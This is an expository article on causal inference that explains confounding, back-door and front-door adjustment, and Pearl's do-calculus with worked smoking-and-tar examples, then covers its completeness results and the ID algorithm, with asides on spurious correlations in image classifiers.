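# Front-door adjustment and the do-calculus: estimating causal effects with unobserved confounders, and reducing spurious correlations in learned models

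## Confounding, causal diagrams and interventions

Front-door adjustment computes the effect of one variable on another from data in which nobody intervened, and it can work even when a common cause of the two is unmeasured. The do-calculus is more general and consists of three rules for rewriting expressions about interventions into expressions about observed data. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced both in *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (1995). They belong to causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what would happen if someone changed something, rather than what tends to occur together. Since about 2020, machine-learning researchers have also built the front-door formula into image classifiers, vision-language networks and prompts for language models, hoping to stop these systems from relying on correlations that fail in new data.

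Confounding makes it difficult both to estimate causal effects and to reduce spurious correlations in learned models. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, and it makes them correlated even if neither affects the other.

### Two examples

In 1957 the *British Medical Journal* wanted the public warned about cigarettes, and the statistician Ronald Fisher objected. In *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking*, Fisher (1957) argued that the association between smoking and lung cancer might also arise because an early stage of the cancer leads people to smoke, or because people's genes influence both smoking and the disease. *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (Fisher, 1958) reported that 24% of 51 identical twin pairs differed distinctly in their smoking habits, compared with 51% of 31 fraternal pairs. Genes therefore probably do affect smoking, but Fisher only presumed that the same genes affect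 lung cancer.

Fisher was wrong to suspect that a gene explained the link between smoking and lung cancer. Pearce and Vandenbroucke (2016), in *Causation, mediation and explanation*, credit the refutation to time trends, because lung cancer had become far more common within a few decades, too fast for a change in the population's genes. Fisher had replied that the rise over time and the gap between smokers and non-smokers need not have the same cause. A study of identical twins of whom only one smoked eventually found more lung cancer in the smokers, but *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* notes that it came out in 1996, decades too late to matter. There are, however, gene variants linked to both smoking and lung cancer. Wang, Broderick and colleagues (2011), in *Chromosome 15q25 (CHRNA3-CHRNA5) Variation Impacts Indirectly on Lung Cancer Risk*, studied one with an odds ratio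 of 1.44 for lung cancer, each copy of which went with about one extra cigarette a day. Researchers have disagreed about whether such variants also cause cancer by a route other than smoking. Pearce and Vandenbroucke suspect that cigarettes per day is too crude a measure of exposure, so that some of the effect of smoking looks like a direct effect of the gene.

The machine-learning example is a classifier that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appeared over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. A standard network trained on these images reached 97.3% accuracy on average but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in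 *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, found the same problem in a newer system, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, which scored 86.5% overall but only 70.6% on the worst combination even when prompted to ignore the background.

If X is smoking, Y is lung cancer and U is the genotype, Fisher's hypothesis is X ← U → Y. The same diagram applies to the bird images, with X as the background and Y as the label. In ordinary photographs, U would be the location, since a lake has both water and ducks. In the pasted pictures, U is the builders' pairing of birds with backgrounds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation* (2025) uses this diagram for classifiers in general, with arrows from a confounder to both a non-causal attribute and the label. The correlation between water and the label is spurious because it does not come from any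 effect of the background on the label, and it can vanish or reverse in new data.

In the smoking example, the dispute is over whether an arrow X → Y exists alongside the fork. In the bird example, everyone agrees that water does not change a bird's species, and the problem is that the network uses the correlation anyway.

Some of these shortcuts don't come from a confounder. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) distinguishes three sources: an unobserved common cause, the label itself, and the selection of training examples. The shortcut in the pasted-bird images arguably comes from the label, because the builders knew the label when they chose the background.

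### Diagrams, equations and interventions

A causal diagram is a graph without cycles whose arrows show which variables may directly affect which. An arrow allows an effect of any size, including none, so the assumptions are in the missing arrows, which rule effects out. In Pearl's opening example, farmers fumigate soil against eelworms, a pest of oats. The diagram has no arrow from the eelworm population before treatment to the oat yield, which means assuming that those eelworms harm the crop only through conditions after the treatment.

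Behind the diagram stands a set of structural equations, one for each variable. Each equation computes a variable from its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and a random disturbance e. For smoking, with both the fork and the disputed arrow, they are:

U = e_U

X = f_X(U, e_X)

Y = f_Y(X, U, e_Y)

The functions f can take any form, and the disturbances are independent of one another. In each equation, the variables on the right determine the one on the left, not the reverse. The third equation describes how cancer arises, and it still holds if something else changes how people come to smoke.

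That makes it possible to define an intervention. The operation do(X = x) represents setting X to x from outside, by deleting the equation for X and substituting x wherever X appears in the others. P(y | do(x)) is the distribution of Y in this altered system, whereas P(y | x) is its distribution among cases in the original system where X happened to equal x. The lecture chapter *Identifying Causal Effects from Observations* describes ordinary conditioning as selecting a sub-population and an intervention as generating a new population. If Fisher's gene exists, today's smokers include an unusually large share of carriers, but a population in which everybody had to smoke would contain carriers at their normal rate.

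Deleting the equation for X removes every arrow into X from the diagram. A randomised trial does this physically, since a coin toss replaces whatever would otherwise decide who gets the treatment, so P(y | x) and P(y | do(x)) are equal. In the bird example, P(waterbird | water) is high in the training set, but P(waterbird | do(water)) is the overall share of waterbirds, because pasting a lake behind a bird doesn't change its species.

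### Which paths carry association

Erasing arrows shows what an intervention does. To compute its result from observed data, we also need to know which correlations a diagram implies, which we can test using d-separation. A path is any sequence of connected arrows, whichever way they point. Each variable in the middle of a path sits in one of three patterns.

- **Chain**, A → B → C. Suppose fumigant affected oats only by killing eelworms: fumigant → eelworms → yield. Fumigant and yield correlate, but among plots with the same number of surviving eelworms the correlation disappears.
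- **Fork**, A ← B → C. Water in the background ← lake → duck. The two ends correlate, and among photographs from the same place they no longer do.
- **Collider**, A → B ← C. Here everything is the other way round: the ends are independent until someone conditions on the middle.

Pearce and Vandenbroucke give an example of a collider in which smoking and salt both raise blood pressure but are otherwise unrelated. Among people with high blood pressure, non-smokers are more likely to eat a lot of salt, because something other than smoking must have raised their blood pressure. Smoking and salt are therefore negatively correlated within this group, though neither affects the other.

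A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no descendants in Z. If Z blocks every path between X and Y, then Z d-separates them, and X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution compatible with the diagram. Controlling for every measured variable is a bad idea because some of them may be colliders, and conditioning on a collider can open a path that was blocked.

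### The back-door criterion

The association between smoking and cancer can travel along two paths. X → Y is the effect itself. X ← U → Y is a back-door path, meaning a path between X and Y that starts with an arrow pointing into X. To estimate the effect, one wants to block the second path and leave the first alone. Pearl's back-door criterion makes this exact. A set Z of measured variables satisfies it if

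1. no variable in Z is a descendant of X (something X affects, directly or through other variables), and
2. Z blocks every back-door path between X and Y.

The first condition is there because a descendant of X may carry part of the effect, in which case holding it fixed removes that part, or it may be a collider. When both conditions hold, the effect follows from back-door adjustment:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

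The right-hand side uses only observed data. The formula also requires positivity, which means that every stratum of Z must contain some cases with X = x.

As a hypothetical example, suppose half the population carries the gene, and 80% of carriers smoke, compared with 20% of non-carriers. Among carriers, 55% of smokers and 40% of non-smokers get lung cancer. Among non-carriers, 30% of smokers and 15% of non-smokers do. Smoking therefore adds 15 percentage points to the risk of lung cancer in each group.

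A researcher who has not tested anyone's genes can compare only the overall cancer rates of smokers and non-smokers. Carriers make up 80% of smokers, so the cancer rate among smokers is 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.50. Carriers make up 20% of non-smokers, so the rate among non-smokers is 0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.20. The difference is 30 percentage points, twice the true effect.

If the gene is measured, back-door adjustment gives 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.425 for do(smoke) and 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.275 for do(not smoke), so the difference is again 15 points. The adjustment differs from the raw comparison only in how it weights each group. The raw comparison uses P(u | x), the group's share among smokers or among non-smokers, while the adjustment uses P(u), its share of the whole population.

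### When nobody has measured the common cause

Fisher's opponents could not have done this calculation, because nobody knew which gene to test for. Could a cleverer analysis of data on smoking and cancer alone have recovered the 15 points?

Pearl calls an effect identifiable if one can compute P(y | do(x)) uniquely from any positive distribution of the observed variables that is compatible with the diagram. Identifiability concerns what one could learn from unlimited data. One can prove that an effect is not identifiable by finding two models that fit the same diagram and produce the same observed distribution but imply different effects.

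Such models are easy to find here. Keep the gene and its influence on smoking as before, and vary only the cancer rates:

| Model | Carrier, smokes | Carrier, does not smoke | Non-carrier, smokes | Non-carrier, does not smoke | Average effect of smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only smoking matters | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | +0.30 |
| Only the gene matters | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
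| Both matter (the example above) | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | +0.15 |
| Smoking protects carriers | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.075 |

In all four rows, half the population smokes, and half of smokers and one in five non-smokers get cancer. The first two rows are enough to show that these figures don't determine the effect of smoking on cancer, and the last row shows that they don't determine even its sign. Even a billion records of smoking and cancer, with no other information, would give no grounds for preferring one row to another.

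Pearl calls this diagram, an arrow X → Y together with an unobserved common cause of X and Y, a bow pattern. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) describes it as the simplest graph in which the effect of X on Y is not identifiable. The data still limit the possible effect. If everybody had to smoke, the half who already smoke would contribute 25 percentage points to the overall cancer rate, and the other half could contribute anything from 0 to 50, so the rate would lie between 25% and 75%. The same reasoning puts the rate between 10% and 60% if nobody smoked. The effect is therefore between −35 and +65 points. For binary variables, such an interval is always 100 points wide and includes zero, so on its own it cannot show whether X affects Y at all.

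A more powerful learning method generally cannot determine the effects of interventions from observational data alone. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) proved that for any system of structural equations, some neural model reproduces it exactly, including the effects of interventions. But training on observational data may not find that model, because other networks fit the data equally well and predict different effects. The observed distribution alone settles the effects of interventions only for a set of systems of measure zero. For all other systems, estimating these effects requires assumptions from outside the data, which a causal diagram can express.

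In the bow pattern, the diagram is not enough to identify the effect of X, so a researcher needs new data. Measuring the gene would allow back-door adjustment, and a randomised experiment would make adjustment unnecessary, but often neither is possible. A variable that affects only X does not solve the problem by itself. Pearl points out that in a trial where patients are free to ignore their assigned treatment, random assignment does not identify the treatment's effect without further assumptions. Another option is perhaps to measure something that lies between smoking and cancer, such as the tar in a smoker's lungs.

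## Computing an effect through a mediator: the front-door formula

Suppose a researcher cannot test anyone's genes but can measure the tar in people's lungs. The effect of smoking on cancer is still identifiable if smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar and the gene affects tar only by making people smoke. Pearl showed this in *Mediating Instrumental Variables* (1993), two years before he named the front-door criterion.

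The method splits smoking's effect on cancer into smoking's effect on tar and tar's effect on cancer. Smoking and tar have no common cause in this example, so comparing smokers with non-smokers gives the effect of smoking on tar. Tar and cancer are confounded, because carriers of the gene smoke more and therefore have more tar. But among smokers, whether someone has tar depends only on factors unrelated to the gene, such as polluted air. Comparing smokers who have tar with smokers who don't therefore gives the effect of tar in smokers, and the same comparison works for non-smokers.

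### The three conditions

The diagram consists of the chain X → M → Y and the fork X ← U → Y, where M is tar. Pearl's front-door criterion sets three conditions on M:

1. M intercepts every directed path from X to Y, meaning every path whose arrows all point from X towards Y.
2. There is no open back-door path from X to M.
3. X blocks every back-door path from M to Y.

Condition 1, full mediation, requires any effect of smoking on cancer to go through tar, so a gas in the smoke that damaged lung cells directly would violate it. M can also be a set of variables, as in the definition in *Finding and Listing Front-door Adjustment Sets* (2022). A researcher who could measure the damage done by the gas might add that damage to M, if the other two conditions still held.

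Condition 2 requires that smoking and tar have no hidden common causes. Cox and Wermuth (1995), in *Discussion of 'Causal diagrams for empirical research' by J. Pearl*, thought that situations where anyone could assume this with confidence were "likely to be exceptional". In the same discussion, Imbens and Rubin suggested that smokers might be more likely to live in cities, where pollution would expose them to more tar. They also complained that Pearl had presented full mediation as the only assumption in the tar example. Pearl apologised for the terse summary, but replied that the diagram plainly shows the other assumption, since its only link between smoking and tar is the arrow.

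Condition 3 forbids common causes of tar and cancer, except those that act on tar through smoking. *An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) gives the example of a hazardous workplace that affects both. If the gene itself made lungs accumulate more tar, it would violate both conditions 2 and 3. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) attributes this concern to the statistician David Freedman, who also worried that smoking might cause cancer directly. Real studies face the same kinds of violation, and a later section covers how to test for them.

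The word "open" in condition 2 corrects Pearl's 1995 wording, which excluded every back-door path from X to M. Taken literally, that wording would have ruled out Pearl's own tar example, which contains the path X ← U → Y ← M. This path creates no confounding between X and M because Y is a collider on it and we don't condition on Y.

Even with the correction, the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, call them "overly conservative" because some of the forbidden paths are harmless if other measured variables block them. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) gives a broader condition under which the same formula is still valid.

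### Two back-door adjustments in a row

*The Effects of Interventions* derives the formula by using back-door adjustment twice. For the effect of smoking on tar, there is no open back-door path and so nothing to adjust for:

P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x)

For the effect of tar on cancer, there is one back-door path, M ← X ← U → Y. Smoking status blocks it, and tar does not affect smoking, so X satisfies the back-door criterion for M and Y. Adjusting for it gives:

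P(y | do(m)) = Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

The last step chains the two effects together:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | do(x)) P(y | do(m))

We can justify this step by considering a population in which everybody has to smoke. Its overall cancer rate is the average of the rates among people with and without tar, weighted by how common tar is. In this population, the gene no longer affects who smokes, so carriers and non-carriers are equally likely to have tar. The people with tar therefore get cancer at the same rate as if someone had put the tar there deliberately. Full mediation also means that their smoking makes no difference once their tar is fixed. So their cancer rate is P(y | do(m)), the quantity from the second adjustment.

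Substituting the two adjustments into the chain gives the front-door formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

Every term on the right-hand side comes from observed data on X, M and Y. *A Proof of the Front-Door Adjustment Formula* (Javidian and Valtorta, 2018) proves the formula for any set of mediators that meets the conditions, using the do-calculus, which the next section explains.

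### Why the inner sum runs over every x′

Smoking appears in the formula in two roles. The x in P(m | x) is the value that the intervention imposes, which affects the result only by changing how much tar people have. The x′ in the inner sum is the smoking behavior people chose for themselves, which gives evidence about their genes. Forcing people to smoke does not change their genes, so the inner sum has to cover the whole population, including people who would not have smoked.

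Pearl's original derivation shows this algebraically. If someone had measured the gene, the effect of tar on cancer would be Σ_u P(y | m, u) P(u). The share of carriers in the population, P(u), is the average of their shares among smokers and among non-smokers, Σ_x′ P(u | x′) P(x′). So

Σ_u P(y | m, u) P(u) = Σ_x′ P(x′) Σ_u P(y | m, u) P(u | x′) = Σ_x′ P(x′) P(y | m, x′)

The second equality holds because tar is independent of the gene among people with the same smoking status, and because smoking has no effect on cancer once tar and the gene are fixed. The gene no longer appears in the expression, although it is still a cause of cancer in the model.

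Averaging over x′ removes the confounding. If we used the imposed value x in both places, the formula would become Σ_m P(m | x) P(y | m, x), which equals P(y | x), the raw cancer rate among smokers or non-smokers.

### Pearl's smoking and tar example

Pearl made up data to show how much the front-door estimate can differ from the raw comparison. In his example, half the population smokes, and 95% of smokers but only 5% of non-smokers have tar in their lungs.

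| Group | Share of population | Cancer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers, no tar | 47.5% | 10% |
| Non-smokers, tar | 2.5% | 5% |
| Smokers, no tar | 2.5% | 90% |
| Smokers, tar | 47.5% | 85% |

The raw cancer rate is 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 85.25% among smokers and 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.75% among non-smokers, so smoking appears to raise the rate by 75.5 percentage points. Among people with the same amount of tar, smokers still get far more cancer.

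To apply the front-door formula, start with the inner sum, which gives the effect of tar. Half the population smokes, so both values of x′ have a weight of 0.5:

P(cancer | do(tar)) = 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.45

P(cancer | do(no tar)) = 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.50

Then weight these two rates by how often people would have tar under each intervention on smoking:

P(cancer | do(smoke)) = 0.95 × 0.45 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.4525

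P(cancer | do(not smoke)) = 0.05 × 0.45 + 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.4975

If the assumptions hold, smoking reduces the risk of cancer by 4.5 percentage points. In these data, the cancer rate is 5 points lower with tar than without it, among both smokers and non-smokers, so tar must be protective, and smoking makes tar much more likely.

Yet across the whole population, 81% of people with tar have cancer, compared with 14% of people without it. That is because 95% of the people with tar are smokers, and smokers are much more likely to carry the gene.

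We can check this answer by hand for one population that would produce the table. Suppose half of people carry the gene, all carriers smoke and nobody else does. Then the smokers' cancer rates in the table are the carriers' rates, and the non-smokers' rates are the non-carriers'. If everybody had to smoke, the carriers' overall cancer rate would stay at 85.25%. Most non-carriers would then have tar, and their rate would fall from 9.75% to 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 5.25%. The average of the two groups' rates is 45.25%, the same answer as before. The gene could also be rarer or less closely tied to smoking, but because the effect is identifiable, any population that fits both the table and the diagram gives 45.25%.

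Pearl invented these numbers to favour the genotype theory, so they are not evidence about real cigarettes. He expected real data to refute the theory by showing that tar raises the risk of cancer in both smokers and non-smokers. *The Effects of Interventions* has a mirrored version, also invented, in which 15% of smokers and 90.25% of non-smokers get cancer, but tar raises the rate by 5 percentage points in each group. The formula then gives a cancer rate of 54.75% under do(smoke) and 50.25% under do(not smoke), so smoking is harmful even though smokers have the lower observed rate.

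The raw rates are still the right ones for prediction. An insurer that wants to know what share of its smoking customers will get cancer should use 85.25%. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Causal Inference*, a blog post that works through Pearl's table, calls this the prediction problem.

### The linear case

In the example, smoking raises the probability of tar by 90 points, tar changes the probability of cancer by −5 points, and the effect of smoking is 0.90 × (−0.05) = −0.045. When the structural equations are linear, the effect of X on Y is likewise a product, this time of two regression coefficients. Suppose the equations are

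X = U + e_X

M = 0.5X + e_M

Y = 0.6M + U + e_Y

where U and the disturbances are independent and each has a variance of 1. Raising X by one unit raises M by 0.5 and therefore Y by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A regression of Y on X alone gives a slope of 0.8, because U pushes X and Y in the same direction.

*Causality* (2020), an online tutorial, computes the effect with two regressions. Regressing M on X gives a coefficient of 0.5, and regressing Y on both M and X gives a coefficient of 0.6 on M. Their product is 0.3, the true effect. Pearl's 1993 version uses standardised variables, so the effect is the correlation between X and M multiplied by the standardised coefficient of M in the second regression.

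The second regression also gives X a coefficient of 0.5, which the researcher discards. This coefficient comes entirely from U, although ordinary mediation analysis would interpret it as the direct effect of X on Y. A direct effect of the same size, with no confounding, would produce the same coefficient, and data on X, M and Y could not distinguish the two cases. The researcher therefore needs knowledge of the subject to justify assuming that M carries the whole effect of X on Y.

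### Why the theorem requires positivity

The theorem also requires P(x, m) > 0, meaning that every combination of smoking and tar occurs in the population, because the inner sum uses the cancer rate for each combination. If no non-smoker had tar, the cancer rate for non-smokers with tar would be undefined, and P(cancer | do(tar)) would be missing one of its two terms. *The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* (2026) makes the same point about back-door adjustment, where the average outcome under a treatment is undefined in any subgroup in which no one received it.

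In the extreme case, all smokers have tar and no non-smokers do. Tar then matches smoking exactly, so measuring it adds no information, and the problem reduces to the bow pattern. In a less extreme case, where all smokers and some non-smokers have tar, the formula still gives the cancer rate under do(smoke), which depends only on the effect of having tar. It can't give the rate under do(not smoke), because that requires the cancer rate of smokers without tar, and there are no such smokers.

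A useful mediator must therefore depend on X without being fully determined by it. Pearl's table barely meets this requirement. A study of 1,000 people would include only about 25 non-smokers with tar and 25 smokers without it, yet the cancer rate among those 25 non-smokers would get half the weight in P(cancer | do(tar)). Pearl warned in 1993 that the method's precision depends on the size of these exceptional groups. When they are small, the effect is still identifiable but harder to estimate.

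### Adjusting for a variable that the treatment affects

Tar is an effect of smoking, and statisticians had long advised against adjusting for anything that the treatment affects. In 1995, Pearl cited four works from 1958 to 1989 that gave this warning. The usual justification was that the total effect already includes whatever passes through the mediator, so there was no point in measuring the mediator only to average over it.

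That argument works when X and Y are unconfounded, because averaging over tar gives P(y | x), which is then the right answer. When they are confounded, P(y | x) is wrong, and the separate relationships of smoking with tar and of tar with cancer contain information that is lost if nobody measures tar.

The old advice not to control for a mediator is still correct for ordinary, one-step adjustment. *Overadjustment bias and unnecessary adjustment in epidemiologic studies* (2009) defines overadjustment bias as controlling for an intermediate variable on the path from exposure to outcome, or for a proxy of one. In Pearl's table, half the population has tar, so putting tar into the back-door formula gives a cancer rate of 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 87.5% for smokers and 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 7.5% for non-smokers. The 80-point difference is further from the true effect of −4.5 points than the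 raw difference was, because holding tar fixed removes the whole effect of smoking and leaves only the confounding. The front-door formula avoids this by adjusting for smoking when estimating the effect of tar and then letting tar vary with smoking, so it never compares smokers with non-smokers who have the same amount of tar.

Pearl therefore overturned only the blanket version of the rule, which not all of the statisticians on the list had held. Rosenbaum (1984), in *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable*, had written that no single course of action suits every observational study, and that estimates could be biased with or without the adjustment. Cox, whose 1958 book was also on the list, replied with Wermuth that the rule in experimental design concerned covariates used to improve precision or detect interactions. They thought the study of intermediate responses deserved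 more attention.

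## Deciding whether an effect can be computed: the do-calculus

The effect of X on Y can be identifiable even when a diagram satisfies neither the back-door nor the front-door criterion. The do-calculus works on any causal diagram. A researcher starts from an expression such as P(y | do(x)) and applies its three rules until only observed quantities remain. Each use of a rule requires a d-separation test on a copy of the diagram with some arrows deleted.

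### The three rules

Deleting the arrows into a variable represents an intervention on it. Deleting the arrows out of it instead removes its effects and leaves only its back-door paths. In the rules, X, Y, Z and W are any non-overlapping sets of variables, and X and W can be empty.

Rule 1 drops or adds an observation:

P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w)

Rule 1 of the do-calculus applies if X and W d-separate Z from Y in the diagram without the arrows into X. This is the usual link between d-separation and independence, applied after the intervention on X. For example, once an experimenter decides who smokes, measuring tar gives no information about genes, so P(u | do(x), m) = P(u | do(x)).

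Rule 2 exchanges an action for an observation:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w)

Rule 2 of the do-calculus, which replaces do(Z) with an observation of Z, applies if X and W d-separate Z from Y after removing the arrows into X and out of Z from the diagram. The only paths left between Z and Y are then back-door paths, so X and W must block all of them. A randomised drug trial has no back-door paths between drug and recovery, so P(recovery | do(drug)) = P(recovery | drug).

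Rule 3 drops or adds an action:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w)

This rule applies if X and W d-separate Z from Y in the diagram with the arrows into X and Z removed. Intervening on Z then cannot change Y. In the bird example, P(waterbird | do(water)) = P(waterbird).

Rule 3 has an exception. If a variable in Z is an ancestor of something in W (in the diagram without the arrows into X), the arrows into that variable stay. To see why, suppose Fisher was right and smoking is harmless, but it stains the fingers. People with stained fingers then have a high cancer rate, because they are mostly smokers and smokers are more likely to carry the gene. If everybody had to smoke, stained fingers would give no information about genes, and people who had them would get cancer at the same rate as everyone else. So P(cancer | do(smoke), stained) differs from P(cancer | stained), even though smoking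 has no effect on cancer. Deleting the arrow from the gene to smoking would wrongly imply that the two are equal.

Rule 1 is redundant. Huang and Valtorta pointed out in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2006) that its result also follows from using Rule 2 to turn z into do(z) and then Rule 3 to drop do(z). Both steps are valid whenever Rule 1 is, because their tests delete more arrows, and deleting arrows never connects variables that were already separated.

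### Deriving the front-door formula

Pearl applied the rules to the tar diagram (X → M → Y and X ← U → Y) in three tasks.

The first task is to find the effect of smoking on tar. Deleting the arrow out of X leaves only X ← U → Y ← M, which the collider Y blocks, so Rule 2 gives:

P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x)

Javidian and Valtorta (2018), in *An Overview of The Back-Door and Front-Door Criteria*, match the variables in each step to the letters in the rules. Here M takes the place of Y in Rule 2, X takes the place of Z, and the other two sets are empty.

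The second task is to find the effect of tar on cancer. The path M ← X ← U → Y is open, so Rule 2 can't immediately turn do(m) into m. Pearl therefore splits the population by smoking status, which needs only ordinary probability:

P(y | do(m)) = Σ_x′ P(y | x′, do(m)) P(x′ | do(m))

Deleting the arrow into M leaves X ← U → Y ← M, where X and M are again independent, so Rule 3 reduces P(x′ | do(m)) to P(x′). Deleting the arrow out of M instead leaves M ← X ← U → Y, which X blocks, so Rule 2 turns P(y | x′, do(m)) into P(y | x′, m). The result is the familiar back-door adjustment:

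P(y | do(m)) = Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

The third task is to find the effect of smoking on cancer. Splitting by tar gives:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(y | m, do(x)) P(m | do(x))

The first task already dealt with P(m | do(x)). But no rule removes do(x) from P(y | m, do(x)), because the path X ← U → Y is open. Pearl gets around this by adding a second intervention. Deleting the arrows into X and out of M leaves only X → M and U → Y, with no path between M and Y, so Rule 2 turns m into do(m):

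P(y | do(x), m) = P(y | do(x), do(m))

Deleting the arrows into both X and M leaves M → Y ← U, with X on its own, so Rule 3 drops do(x) and only P(y | do(m)) remains.

Substituting the results of the first two tasks gives the front-door formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

The derivation also shows where each assumption matters. If smoking also caused cancer directly, only the last use of Rule 3 would fail, because an arrow X → Y would remain in the diagram. A hidden common cause of smoking and tar would invalidate the first task, and a hidden common cause of tar and cancer would invalidate the second.

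### Are three rules enough?

Failing to find a derivation does not prove that an effect is unidentifiable. The researcher may have missed a derivation, or the calculus may need a fourth rule, which Pearl left as an "open question" in 1995. Derivations can be hard to find because, as Tian and Shpitser (2009) note in *On Identifying Causal Effects*, there is no general guidance on which rule to apply next. The front-door derivation, for example, has to add one intervention to remove another.

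In 2006, Shpitser and Pearl and, independently, Huang and Valtorta proved that the rules are complete, meaning that the three rules and ordinary probability calculations are enough to derive any identifiable effect. *Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models* gives Shpitser and Pearl's proof. Both proofs rely on an algorithm that finds a formula for every identifiable effect. Huang and Valtorta showed that Rules 2 and 3 and ordinary probability can reproduce each of the algorithm's steps, so the rules can derive every effect that the algorithm can compute.

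*Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2006) extended the result to conditional effects, such as the effect of a drug among patients with a certain test result. Other researchers extended the result to some combinations of observational and experimental data.

The do-calculus is not complete for every combination of datasets. Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, formally defined completeness and confirmed that the rules meet the definition when a single dataset covers all the measured variables. They then found a counterexample that uses several partial datasets. Suppose the diagram is A ← B ← U → C → D, and three separate studies have measured B with C, B with D, and A with C. Together these studies determine the joint distribution of A and D, but no sequence of the rules derives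 it.

This is because the rules can only add, subtract, multiply and divide the observed probabilities. In the binary models that Kivva and colleagues use for their proof, the correlation between A and D equals the A–C correlation times the B–D correlation, divided by the B–C correlation. This formula divides by zero when B and C are uncorrelated, although the answer is then zero. They proved that no other formula using only these four operations works for every model either. Solving a set of linear equations still gives the answer. So for researchers who combine partial datasets, a failed derivation does not prove that the data are insufficient, even if they have tried every possible sequence of rules.

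### Splitting the diagram into confounded components

The algorithm behind the 2006 proofs builds on earlier work by Jin Tian and Pearl. They represented each hidden common cause by a double-headed arrow, so the tar diagram becomes X → M → Y with X ↔ Y. Two variables belong to the same confounded component if a path of only double-headed arrows connects them. The tar diagram has two components, {X, Y} and {M}.

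Tian and Pearl proved that one can always compute the distribution of a whole component under an intervention on all the other variables. In the tar diagram, these distributions are:

P(x, y | do(m)) = P(x) P(y | m, x)

P(m | do(x, y)) = P(m | x)

Their product is P(x, m, y), the observed distribution. The effect is difficult to compute when it requires the distribution of only part of a component, such as Y without X.

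The ID algorithm (short for "identification") computes P(y | do(x)) as follows:

1. Delete X from the diagram. Keep Y and every variable that still affects Y.
2. Split what remains into confounded components. The effect is the product of the components' distributions, each under an intervention on all the other variables, summed over every remaining variable except Y.
3. For each of these components, call it C, find the component T of the original diagram that contains it. Sum out every variable in T that is not an ancestor of C, counting only arrows between members of T. Split what is left into components again, keep the one that contains C, and repeat until only C remains. If T is still larger than C and there is nothing to sum out, the effect is not identifiable.

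In the tar diagram, deleting X leaves M → Y. The double-headed arrow disappears along with X, so M and Y are now separate components, and the effect is:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | do(x, y)) P(y | do(x, m))

M was already a component of the original diagram, so its term is P(m | x). Y was part of the component {X, Y}, whose term is P(x′) P(y | m, x′). Smoking affects cancer only through tar, which is outside that component, so X is not an ancestor of Y within it. The algorithm can therefore sum out X, which gives Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′), the inner sum of the front-door formula.

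Now suppose a gas in the smoke also damages lung cells directly, which adds an arrow X → Y. The first two steps are the same. In the third, X is an ancestor of Y within {X, Y}, so there is nothing to sum out, and the algorithm fails.

We can confirm that this effect is unidentifiable using two models from the first section, one in which only smoking matters and one in which only the gene does. Add tar to both, and suppose that 95% of smokers and 5% of non-smokers have it, whatever their genes, and that it is harmless. Both models fit the new diagram, because an arrow allows an effect of zero. They also give the same frequency for every combination of smoking, tar and cancer, but smoking raises the cancer rate by 30 percentage points in one model and not at all in the other.

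### Hedges

The structure that makes the algorithm fail is called a hedge. It consists of two sets of variables, one inside the other, that meet these conditions:

- Double-headed arrows connect all the variables within each set.
- The larger set includes at least one treatment variable, and the smaller set includes none.
- Both sets have the same roots, which are variables in the smaller set that every other member can reach by following arrows within its own set.
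- The roots affect the outcome (or are the outcome) by a route that avoids the treatment.

In the gas example, the smaller set is {Y}, the larger set is {X, Y}, and the root is Y. The bow pattern contains the same hedge.

If a diagram contains a hedge for an effect, there are two models that fit the diagram and the observed data but give different values for the effect. Pearl noted that adding any arrow or hidden common cause between two measured variables in the tar diagram makes the effect of smoking unidentifiable. So if such an addition violates a front-door condition and the researcher has measured only smoking, tar and cancer, they can't recover the effect without further assumptions.

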